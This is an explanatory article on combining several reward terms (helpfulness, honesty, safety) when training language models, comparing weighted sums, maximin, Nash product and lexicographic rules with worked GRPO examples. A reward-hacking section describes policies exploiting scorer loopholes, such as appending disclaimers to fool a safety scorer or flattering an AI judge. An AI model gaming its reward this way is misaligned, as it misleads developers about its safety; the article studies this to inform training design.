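# Worst-case aggregation of multiple reward terms: how maximin, Nash-product and lexicographic rules behave in training

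## Rewards made of several terms, and how a model is trained on them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A language model writes an answer to a prompt, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more probable. The algorithm requires one number per answer, but developers usually want several things from an answer, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, and they often score each one separately. Each of these scores is a reward term, and the function that turns the terms into one number or ranking is an aggregation rule.

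Most developers combine the terms in a weighted sum, multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, was a term for the accuracy of the answer plus a weighted term for its format. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with more complicated mixtures, Kimi k1.5 and GLM-4.5V. Kimi k1.5's developers combined automatic checks, learned scoring models and a weighted term for length. GLM-4.5V's training report warned that a weak reward signal for one capability can disrupt training in other domains. Someone has to tune the weights by hand, and the terms can reward conflicting behavior.

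A weighted sum also lets a high score on one term make up for a failure on another. Worst-case aggregation covers the rules that limit or forbid this compensation, chiefly maximin, the Nash product and lexicographic order. The effect of such a rule on a model depends a good deal on how the training algorithm uses the combined reward, so this section describes the algorithm first.

### From a score to a change in the model

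The model being trained is called a policy. For each prompt $x$, it gives every possible output $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The goal of training is to raise the average reward, which is found by multiplying each output's probability by its reward $R(y)$ and adding up the results.

The parameters appear in the probabilities and nowhere else in that sum. For a given text, $R(y)$ is a fixed number, whatever procedure produced it. To find out how the average reward changes with $\theta$, one therefore differentiates only the probabilities. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, but a small algebraic step (the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm) turns the sum into an average over outputs that the model itself produces, and sampling can estimate that. The result is the policy gradient:

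$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make output $y$ more probable. $A(y)$ is the advantage, which is the reward of $y$ minus a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. Training makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one, and makes the estimate less noisy.

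The formula contains no derivative of the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the belief that it does as a common misunderstanding, and notes that the same method works when the reward comes from a simulator, a physical robot, a model of human preferences or a pass/fail check that has no gradient.

A developer can combine the terms with any function and still train with the policy gradient. The function can be the minimum, which has a kink wherever two terms are equal, or include a condition that switches a term on and off. However, the update uses only the combined reward. If three terms are combined into a reward of 0.3, the update contains no information about which term was low, or whether the others were excellent or barely better than the low one. The model can learn which term to fix only by comparison, when another output to a similar prompt does better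 on that term and gets a higher reward.

### Comparing outputs within a group

Many current systems compute the advantage by Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically of about the same size as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ outputs to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), scores each one, and computes

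$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Every token of output $i$ (a token is a word or a piece of one) then gets the same advantage $A_i$. The full method also caps how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a frozen reference copy, but neither of these depends on how many terms the reward has.

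GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the outputs to a prompt and divides by their spread, which removes the reward's absolute level and scale. Doubling all rewards, or adding ten to them, leaves the advantages unchanged. If every output to a prompt is terrible, the least terrible still gets a positive advantage. An aggregation rule therefore affects GRPO only through the relative differences in reward it creates among outputs to the same prompt.

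When nearly all outputs in a group score alike, the spread is small, so dividing by it gives the few exceptions very large advantages. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that these groups include the hardest prompts, where only one or two outputs found the right answer and the model has the most to learn from them. When all rewards in a group are identical, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, as Shen and colleagues explain, and either way the model learns nothing from that prompt.

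### Three outputs and three terms

Suppose a model has produced three outputs to one prompt, and three scorers have rated them on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Output | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **2.1** | 0.3 | 0.243 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | **0.6** | 0.216 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | **0.280** |

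*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard terms for comparing such outputs. One output dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. An output that nothing dominates is Pareto optimal, which means that raising any of its terms requires lowering another. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal among themselves. A fourth output D with scores (0.7, 0.6, 0.5) would not be, since C matches it on safety and beats it on the other two terms. D would still be *weakly* Pareto optimal, because no output beats it on all three terms at once. The scores of all Pareto optimal outputs form the Pareto front. Pareto optimality only excludes dominated outputs, so the choice among A, B and C depends on the aggregation rule.

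The plain sum ranks A first, although its safety score is half of B's, because A's high helpfulness and honesty make up for its low safety, which is what compensation means here. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, illustrate it with two responses that have the same total. One is helpful but dangerously harmful, and the other is helpful enough and stays within the acceptable limit of harm. Training on the total treats them as equals. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also object that a sum values an improvement on a term that is already satisfactory as highly as the same improvement on a term that is unacceptably low.

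The obvious reply is to give safety more weight. In the example this works, up to a point. With weights of 1 on the other two terms, A comes first as long as the weight on safety is below 1.5, C comes first between 1.5 and 3, and B comes first above 3. But a weight is an exchange rate, and it sets a price for safety without taking safety off the market. At a weight of 2, C beats A by 2.5 to 2.4. Then let the model polish A until it scores a perfect 1.0 on helpfulness and honesty, with safety still at 0.3. The total rises to 2.6 and the unsafe output is back on top. A much larger weight would block that trade, and would also make a trivial gain in safety worth a large loss of everything else. (Chen and colleagues note a further limit: where the Pareto front has a concave shape, a weighted sum finds only its endpoints.)

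The alternatives handle the same three outputs differently.

Maximin judges an output by its lowest term and prefers the output whose lowest term is highest. That is B, at 0.6.

The Nash product rule subtracts a chosen zero point from each term, multiplies the results, and selects the option with the highest product. With the zero point at 0, option C has the highest product, 0.28.

A lexicographic rule ranks the terms by importance and uses a lower-ranked term only when all higher-ranked ones are tied or have reached a set threshold. If safety ranks first and has no threshold, B wins on safety alone. If the rule is instead "safety at least 0.5, then helpfulness", A is ruled out and C beats B on helpfulness.

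Training does more than pick a winner, since every output in the group gets an advantage. Treating A, B and C as a GRPO group of three gives these values:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1.07 | −1.34 | +0.27 |
| Minimum | −1.34 | +1.07 | +0.27 |
| Product | −0.13 | −1.16 | +1.28 |

Switching from the sum to the minimum exactly swaps the advantages of A and B. With the same scorers, the update pushes the model towards the unsafe output A under the sum (+1.07) and somewhat harder away from it under the minimum (−1.34). The product puts C first but penalises the evenly balanced B far more than A, which has the lowest safety score in the group. A product therefore limits compensation between the terms but does not eliminate it. Lexicographic order has no row because it yields a ranking, which must be converted into numbers before GRPO can use it.

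### What a single number leaves out

Aggregating the terms before normalising discards distinctions that a developer might care about. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two outputs and two terms, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose one output satisfies neither term. If the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1. If it satisfies both, the totals are 0 and 2, and one would expect a stronger push towards it. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (the paper uses the sample standard deviation, which gives smaller figures than the population formula would). *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves that, for weighted sums, many different combinations of terms lead to the same advantage and the update depends only on the total. The minimum and the product have the same problem, since they also map many combinations to one number.

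To fix this, Liu and colleagues normalise each term separately within the group and then add the results. The output that satisfies both terms then gets +1.41 instead of +0.71. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and coding, this trained models better than ordinary GRPO did. But because the method still adds the terms, a high score on one can still make up for a low score on another. For A, B and C, the three terms have the same spread, so normalising them separately before adding gives the same advantages as the plain sum (+1.07, −1.34 and +0.27), and the unsafe output still gets the highest.

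Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that rewards with several objectives should be studied as a subject in their own right. A commenter on their essay objected that once a function has turned the scores into one number, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated reward. This is right for policy-gradient training, where the algorithm is the same and the rules differ only in the numbers they give it. But the commenter also saw value in keeping the separate scores, because a person can inspect them and can change how they are combined while the system is running.

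Smith and colleagues also list the problem of putting the terms on comparable scales, which the simple example leaves out. Calling safety the lowest term is meaningful only if its score of 0.3 and the helpfulness score of 0.9 are on the same scale, and scores from separately trained models seldom are.

### Reward hacking

Each term is also only a proxy for what people value, so a policy can raise the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. Shen and colleagues review the common kinds of scorer, all of which are vulnerable to it. A fixed rule can have loopholes, such as a set of test cases that a program can pass without solving the task. A scoring model trained on human judgements becomes unreliable once training has pushed the policy towards outputs unlike those in the scoring model's own training data. A language model acting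 as judge can give higher scores to outputs because they are long or flattering. The standard restraint is the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, which limits how far the policy can exploit such errors.

A reward with several terms gives the policy another way to exploit it, because the policy can raise the aggregate through whichever term is easiest to raise. Weighting the terms may only delay this. In the experiments of *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), the weights affected when an auxiliary term took over training, but not where training ended up.

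A worst-case rule changes which term's score is worth inflating, but it can't correct an inflated score. Suppose the safety scorer responds mostly to disclaimers, and the model learns to append one to output A. The text is as unsafe as before, but its scores are now (0.9, 0.9, 0.7). It dominates B and C and comes first under the sum, the minimum, the product and both versions of the lexicographic rule.

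## What maximin, the Nash product and lexicographic order each ask for

Economists and philosophers developed these rules to judge how well a society or a bargain treats several people, by combining numbers that measure how well off each person is. The same mathematics applies to reward terms, although some of the reasons for using it do not. Below, an outcome has scores $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$, one for each of $n$ reward terms, and higher is better.

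### Maximin and leximin

Maximin selects the outcome with the highest $\min_i r_i$. The lowest-scoring term is the binding term. Safety is the binding term for outputs A (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) and C (0.8, 0.7, 0.5), while all three terms tie in B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6).

The usual source for the principle is the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He measured how well off people are by goods such as income and opportunity, which are easier to compare between people than happiness.

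Maximin can tie two outputs even when one is better. If we add an output E that scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.6), it matches B on honesty and safety and is much better on helpfulness, but both have a minimum of 0.6, so maximin allows either. A maximin choice is always weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better on every term, because such an outcome would have a higher minimum. But the choice may still be dominated, as B is by E. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, note that maximin often gives inefficient solutions.

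The economist Amartya Sen proposed a fix in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), now known as leximin. It sorts each outcome's scores from lowest to highest and compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those tie, and so on. B and E tie in the first two positions, and E wins in the third. If one outcome dominates another, each of its sorted scores is at least as high and at least one is higher, so leximin ranks the dominating outcome higher, and its choice is always Pareto optimal. But as with maximin, gains in other scores can't make up for a lower minimum, so (0.60, 0.60, 0.60) still beats (0.59, 1, 1).

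### The Nash product

John Nash's paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) concerns two people who can agree on any outcome in some set. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback payoff, and the pair of fallback payoffs is the disagreement point. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining*, give the version for any number of parties, which selects the outcome that maximises

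$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - d_i)$$

where $x_i$ is what party $i$ gets and $d_i$ is its fallback. Only outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback are eligible. Without that restriction, two losses would multiply to a positive number and look like a success.

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The choice must be Pareto optimal. If swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they must gain equally (symmetry). Changing the zero or unit of one party's scale must not affect the choice, provided the fallback changes with it (invariance). Removing unchosen options must not affect the choice either (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

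The proof for two parties assumes that the set of possible payoffs is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. Invariance lets us rescale the problem so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the outcome with the highest product of gains is (1, 1). No possible outcome can then lie above the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, because a small step from (1, 1) towards that outcome would raise the product above 1. We can therefore enlarge the set to the whole triangle under the line. The triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Shrinking the triangle back to the original set removes only unchosen options, so (1, 1) remains the choice.

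Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura adapted this to judge whole societies in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They replaced the fallback with an origin, one of the worst states imaginable for everyone, and multiplied people's gains from there. In *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues give typical modern reasons for using the product: it is Pareto efficient, does not depend on units of measurement, and penalises inequality more gently than maximin.

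Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which network engineers call proportional fairness. In a convex set of outcomes, moving from the one with the highest product to any other changes the parties' payoffs by percentages that add up to zero or less, and the name comes from this property. Moving from C to B changes the three scores by −25%, −14% and +20%, a total of −19%. Moving from C to A changes them by +12.5%, +28.6% and −40%, a total of about +1%, even though C has the higher product. The property need not hold exactly here because three separate outputs do not form a convex set.

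### Lexicographic order

Lexicographic order compares two outcomes on the first ranked term where they differ, as a dictionary does with letters. Leximin does the same with each outcome's scores sorted from lowest to highest, so the first comparison may be between different terms. If a lexicographic order ranks safety first, safety is compared first even when it has the highest score. Rawls also used a lexicographic order, putting basic liberties ahead of the distribution of income. Peter Fishburn surveyed the mathematics in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (1974).

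Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function can turn a strict lexicographic order over continuous scores into a single number. Suppose there are two terms and safety comes first. For each safety level $s$, the function would have to give $(s, 1)$ a higher value than $(s, 0)$, leaving a gap between the two values, and the gaps for different safety levels could not overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. Rounding the scores avoids this problem. If scores from 0 to 1 are rounded to the nearest tenth and counted in tenths, each is a whole number from 0 to 10. Then 121 × safety + 11 × honesty + helpfulness reproduces the order exactly, because the two lower terms add up to at most 120.

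In practice, continuous scores almost never tie, so lexicographic order hardly ever uses the lower-ranked terms. If safety ranks first, a safety score of 0.601 beats 0.600 whatever the other terms are. Developers therefore often set a threshold $t_i$ for each term except the last and compare $\min(r_i, t_i)$ instead of $r_i$. Two safety scores above the threshold then count as a tie.

### From the average to the minimum

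The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the generalised $p$-means:

$$M_p(r) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for $p$ from 1 down to minus infinity and requires every score to be positive. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum.

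The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but it has a limit as $p \to 0$. For small $p$, $r_i^{\,p}$ is approximately $1 + p \log r_i$, so the average in the brackets is about $1 + \frac{p}{n}\sum_i \log r_i$. Raising this to the power $1/p$ gives, in the limit, the exponential of the average logarithm. This is the geometric mean, $(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n)^{1/n}$, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product.

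When $p = -k$ for large positive $k$ and the lowest score is $m$, the sum of the $r_i^{-k}$ is at least $m^{-k}$, because it includes that term, and at most $n\,m^{-k}$. So $M_{-k}$ lies between $m$ and $n^{1/k} m$. As $k$ grows, $n^{1/k}$ approaches 1, so $M_{-k}$ approaches the minimum $m$.

| $p$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **0.700** | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.624 | 0.600 | **0.654** |
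| −1 | 0.540 | 0.600 | **0.641** |
| −10 | 0.335 | **0.600** | 0.556 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.300 | **0.600** | 0.500 |

Lowering $p$ never raises the value. B stays at 0.6 because its scores are equal, while A falls fastest. A ranks first when $p$ is above about 0.44, C when $p$ is between about −4.3 and 0.44, and B when $p$ is lower still. A developer who finds the product too lenient and the minimum too harsh can therefore choose an intermediate $p$.

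Choosing $p$ in advance is hard because, as Kim and colleagues warn, a small change in $p$ can lead to a very different best policy. Their algorithm finds a small set of policies that together come close to the best for every $p$, and a person then chooses among them. They also give a value of $p$ below which the family behaves like the minimum. A policy that is best at $p = -\ln n / \ln(1/\alpha)$ achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible value at every lower $p$. With three terms and $\alpha = 0.9$, this $p$ is about −10.4.

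Swapping two scores doesn't change the result for any member of the family. Those with $p$ below 1 also favour equality. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, express this as the Pigou–Dalton principle: moving some score from a higher term to a lower one, without reversing their order, must improve the outcome. Such a transfer leaves the sum unchanged. The sum also ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4), an example from the same paper, while the product ranks (4, 4) higher, at 16 against 0.

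Fan and colleagues describe the extreme case of the family as leximin, while the formula's limit is the plain minimum. Both descriptions are right. The *values* converge to the minimum, which is the same for B and E. But E has the higher value at every finite $p$, and for any two outcomes whose sorted scores differ, the *ranking* agrees with leximin when $p$ is sufficiently negative.

Someone who favours equality to some degree could defend choosing A, B or C. Michailidis and colleagues use a test called Lorenz dominance, which sorts each output's scores from lowest to highest and compares the running totals. These are (0.3, 1.2, 2.1) for A, (0.6, 1.2, 1.8) for B and (0.5, 1.2, 2.0) for C. No output's totals are at least as high as another's in every position, so the test doesn't rule any of them out.

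### What the rules assume about measurement

So far the three scorers have shared a scale. Suppose someone now changes how the safety scorer reports its results but leaves the outputs the same. The table shows the winner under each rule.

| Safety scores | Sum | Minimum | Product | Safety first | Safety ≥ 0.5, then helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | A | B | C | B | C |
| Doubled | C | C | C | B | A |
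| Multiplied by 4 | B | A | C | B | A |
| Raised by 0.5 | A | A | A | B | A |

Maximin requires levels that are comparable across terms. Applying the same increasing function to every term, such as squaring them, preserves the ranking, but transforming only one term can change it. Multiplying the safety scores by 4 gives 1.2, 2.4 and 2.0. Safety is then no longer the lowest term for any output, and maximin selects the output with the worst safety of the three. Under the sum, the same change gives safety more weight, and B wins. When scales are badly matched, maximin can therefore protect the weakest term less well than the sum does.

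Rescaling a term doesn't change which output has the highest product, because multiplying one term by 4 multiplies every product by 4. Fan and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since nobody has to tune the relative scales of the terms. However, the product needs a zero point for each term, and the choice of zero affects the result as much as a weight would. In the example, moving the zero for safety can make any of the three outputs win. A wins if the zero is below about −0.15, C wins between about −0.15 and 0.32, and B wins above 0.32, where A falls below zero and drops out.

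The sum, by contrast, ignores a shift in one term, since every total moves by the same amount, but the terms must have comparable units. Strict lexicographic order depends only on the order of scores within each term, so any change to the safety scale that preserves that order leaves B first. However, the developer has to rank the terms. Thresholds bring the measurement problem back, because "at least 0.5" is meaningful only if 0.5 stands for a definite degree of safety.

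These requirements are a problem for scorers that learn from human comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding a constant to every score for a prompt would fit the data equally well, and the constant could differ for each prompt.

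Such a scorer has a unit, since a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. But it has no fixed zero, and its levels cannot be compared with those of another scorer. Its output therefore suits a weighted sum better than maximin or the Nash product. GRPO subtracts the average reward, which removes an arbitrary constant from a sum but not from a minimum or a product. A developer can set a zero by hand, for example at the score of the reference model's own answer, but must then justify that choice.

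Another approach is to divide each term by the highest score that any available outcome achieves on it. In *Tight Bounds for the Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2025) explain that scores that only represent preferences can be rescaled freely, but rescaling would destroy the meaning of scores measured in years of life, minutes of delay or sums of money. For two parties, maximin on the rescaled scores is the bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975.

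In the example, the best available scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. After division by these, the lowest scores of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.78, so C wins instead of B. Adding a useless but very safe output F, with scores (0.1, 0.1, 1.0), raises the best available safety score to 1.0. The lowest scores of A, B and C become 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50, so B wins. F changes the choice even though it is not a serious candidate. This violates Nash's condition on irrelevant alternatives, which Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced with a different condition.

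### What the product guarantees when dividing goods

Much of the recent enthusiasm for the Nash product comes from work on sharing out items that cannot be split, such as the furniture in an inheritance. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items in it. It proves that the division with the highest product of people's values for their own bundles is Pareto optimal and "envy-free up to one good", meaning that if one person envies another's bundle, removing a single item from that bundle would end the envy.

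Suppose the Nash product is at its maximum, but Ann would still envy Ben's bundle no matter which single item were removed from it. Among Ben's items that Ann values, one has the lowest ratio of his value to hers, and this ratio is no higher than the ratio for his whole bundle. Because Ann's envy is so large, if that item moves to her, her proportional gain outweighs his proportional loss. The product then rises, which contradicts the assumption that it was at its maximum.

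Neither the highest sum nor the highest minimum guarantees this. Maximizing the product also gives each of $n$ people at least a fraction $2/(1+\sqrt{4n-3})$ of their maximin share. A person's maximin share is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into $n$ bundles and taking the worst one. The fraction is 0.62 for two people, 0.5 for three and 0.28 for ten, and no better general guarantee is possible for this rule. In 1,281 real divisions from the website Spliddit, the rule gave everyone their full share more than 95% of the time, and never less than three quarters of it.

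A Spliddit user's complaint shows the difference in practice. The site's older algorithm had divided five equally valued items among three people as 3, 1 and 1. The Nash product selects 2, 2 and 1, since 2 × 2 × 1 is greater than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit adopted the Nash product in 2016.

The guarantee needs a special procedure when every possible division leaves somebody with nothing, because all the products are then zero and the rule cannot rank them. Caragiannis and colleagues first find the largest group of people who can all get something, then maximise the product within that group. They also show that the envy guarantee can fail when items are partial substitutes. In *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah prove only half of the original envy guarantee for a broad class of restrictions on who can receive what.

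### The price of fairness

Protecting the worst-off party usually lowers the total. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis measured by how much in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). Their measure is the fraction of the highest possible total that a fair rule gives up:

$$\text{price of fairness} = 1 - \frac{\text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{highest possible total}}$$

They assumed a convex set of outcomes and, for their simplest bounds, that all $n$ parties have the same highest achievable score. Under these assumptions, the price of fairness is at most $1 - 4n/(n+1)^2$ for max-min fairness (leximin on these scores) and $1 - (2\sqrt{n} - 1)/n$ for proportional fairness, with the zero point at 0. The second bound is exact only when $\sqrt{n}$ is a whole number. Cao and colleagues later found the exact worst case for every $n$.

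| Parties | Max-min | Proportional, 2011 bound | Proportional, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

A simple example shows where the max-min figures come from. Two parties share one unit of a resource. Raising the first party's score from 0 to 1 takes half a unit, and raising the second's takes a full unit. The highest total comes from raising the first party to 1 and using the remainder on the second, for 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Max-min fairness equalises the scores at 2/3 each, for a total of 1.33, which is one ninth below the highest. The Nash product happens to select the same outcome as the sum here, so it loses none of the total.

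Suppose ten parties share one unit of a resource, and each can score at most 1. Five need 0.1 units per point of score, and the other five need 1 unit per point. The highest possible total is 5.5, reached by bringing the first five to 1 and giving the remaining half unit to one of the others. If all ten must score the same, each gets about 0.18, for a total of 1.8. This is two thirds lower because nearly all of the resource goes to the five parties that need more of it per point.

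The product has a different worst case, in which three parties each need a third of a unit of the resource to reach a score of 1 and the other seven each need a full unit. Maximizing the sum raises the first three to 1 and gives the others nothing, for a total of 3. Maximizing the product gives each party a tenth of the resource, so the first three score 0.3 each and the other seven score 0.1 each, for a total of 1.6.

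These figures are all worst cases. In the running example, choosing C instead of A lowers the total by 4.8%, and choosing B lowers it by 14.3%. The bounds grow when the parties' highest achievable scores differ, and are largest when one party can gain a great deal and the others very little.

### When the parties are reward terms

The definitions, the facts about Pareto optimality and the invariance properties apply to any list of numbers, including reward terms. The price-of-fairness bounds also apply if the scores meet their conditions. One condition is that the set of achievable scores is convex, which holds for average scores when a policy can choose randomly between outputs. But the "price" is a loss in the sum of the scores, and developers who adopt maximin usually do so because they distrust that sum. Losing two thirds of it matters only to the extent that it measures something worth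 having.

The envy guarantee has no direct counterpart for reward terms. Envy requires someone to value another person's bundle by their own standards, but an honesty score does not value anything, and the terms do not divide up a stock of goods. Tasks where each step benefits one term at the expense of the others are a closer match. Fan and colleagues construct such a task, in which an agent hands out items one at a time, and use it to prove that even finding a policy close to the best average Nash product is computationally intractable in general.

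The moral argument for the rules does not carry over either. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off because they are separate people, and another person's gain does not compensate them. A low helpfulness score is not a hardship for anyone, so the reason for protecting a reward term must come from what the term measures. That reason may be much stronger for safety than for formatting. Symmetry is compelling between people, but it needs a separate defence between reward terms. Without one, a developer can give the terms different exponents in the Nash product, or rank them.

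The disagreement point also loses its natural meaning, which is what each bargainer gets if talks fail. Honesty and safety have no such fallback, so someone has to invent one. Zeng and colleagues treat groups of people in a dataset as bargaining over each model update, and they set the fallback at making no update.

There is also no natural way to count reward terms. Suppose a developer splits honesty into two scorers that always agree. This doesn't change the minimum or the lexicographic ranking, but the product now counts honesty twice. A then scores 0.219 and C scores 0.196, so A wins because of the split, even though it has the worst safety.

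## Minimum of averages or average of minimums

The rules described so far compare single outcomes, but a trained model produces many outputs. A developer who wants to raise the worst term can average each term over those outputs and then take the minimum, or take the minimum for each output and then average. These two objectives can favour different policies.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, each scored on helpfulness and safety: a helpful but dangerous answer X = (1, 0), a refusal Y = (0, 1), and a cautious partial answer Z = (0.4, 0.4). A policy that produces X half the time and Y half the time averages 0.5 on each term, so its minimum of averages is 0.5. Each output has a minimum of 0, so the policy's average of minimums is 0. A policy that always produces Z scores 0.4 on both aggregates.

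Maximising the minimum of averages therefore selects the mix of X and Y, while maximising the average of minimums selects Z. The Nash product's choice also depends on the order of averaging, because with the zero points at 0 the geometric mean gives exactly the same figures as the minimum. A weighted sum makes the same choice in either order because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums.

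Ordinary GRPO training with the minimum as its reward optimises the average of minimums. If a group contains X, Y and Z once each, their rewards are 0, 0 and 0.4, and their advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. To optimise the minimum of averages, the algorithm must first find the term with the lowest average over many outputs and then train on that term. If the policy writes X more often than Y, that term is safety. The same group then has rewards of 0, 1 and 0.4 and advantages of −1.14, +1.30 and −0.16. The update makes refusals more likely and the compromise Z slightly less likely. Once refusals are more common than dangerous answers, helpfulness has the lower average and the update makes X more likely.

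### The two standard criteria

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have names for these objectives. A return is the total reward from one episode, meaning one complete run of a task, usually with later rewards discounted. To scalarise is to turn several returns into one number. If $G$ is the list of returns and $u$ is the aggregation rule, the criteria are

$$\text{scalarised expected returns (SER)} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big), \qquad \text{expected scalarised returns (ESR)} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big].$$

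When $u$ is the minimum, SER is the minimum of averages and ESR is the average of minimums. ESR cannot exceed SER here, because the average of the minimums is no higher than the average of any one term. Fan and colleagues point out that the same inequality holds for every concave rule, including the geometric mean.

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends SER when a user benefits from many executions of the policy and ESR when the user depends on a single one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses medical treatment as an example of the ESR case, because each patient cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average over all patients. A traffic light that the same drivers pass every day is closer to the SER case, since a shorter wait tomorrow can make up for a long one today.

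When a language model gives one person a dangerous answer, needlessly refusing another person does not undo the harm. The average of minimums therefore seems right for safety and helpfulness. The minimum of averages makes more sense when each term represents the interests of a group that uses the model many times.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a further option, which is to apply the rule to the rewards at every step and add up the results. This suits a task where some momentary combinations are dangerous in themselves. The three options already disagree in a task with two steps, where the agent chooses X, Y or Z at each step:

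| Behaviour | Minimum of average totals | Average minimum of totals | Sum of step minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One coin toss: X twice or Y twice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z twice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

### Finding the best minimum of averages

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train an agent on the minimum of averages. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, written $d(s,a)$. The average return on term $k$ is then

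$$J_k = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_k(s,a),$$

which is linear in $d$. The conditions that make $d$ achievable are linear too: they say that the agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, allowing for the starting state and the discount. To handle the minimum, one adds a variable $c$ and maximises it subject to $c \le J_k$ for every term. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently if the rewards and the workings of the environment are known.

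Every linear program has a mirror image, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual leads back to weighted sums:

$$\max_\pi \min_k J_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_{w} \max_\pi \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The best achievable minimum equals the best achievable weighted sum under the least favourable weights. In the example, with weight $w$ on helpfulness, the best weighted sum is the largest of $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. It is lowest at $w = 0.5$, where it equals 0.5, the score of the mix.

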